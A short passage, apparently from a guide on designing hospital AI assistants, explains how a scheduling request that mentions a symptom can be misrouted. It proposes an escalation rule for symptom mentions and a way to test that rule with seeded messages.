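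All of these arrangements, including gates and two-step designs, can fail if a request is sent to the wrong place. A patient might write, "Please move my appointment to next month, the chest pain has eased off." That looks like a scheduling request, and an office assistant with a sensible 50% threshold would change the date. The office prompt therefore needs a clinical rule to pass on any message that mentions a symptom. The hospital can test the rule by hiding symptoms in routine office messages, and by including harmless mentions of illness to see how often the assistant passes those on too.
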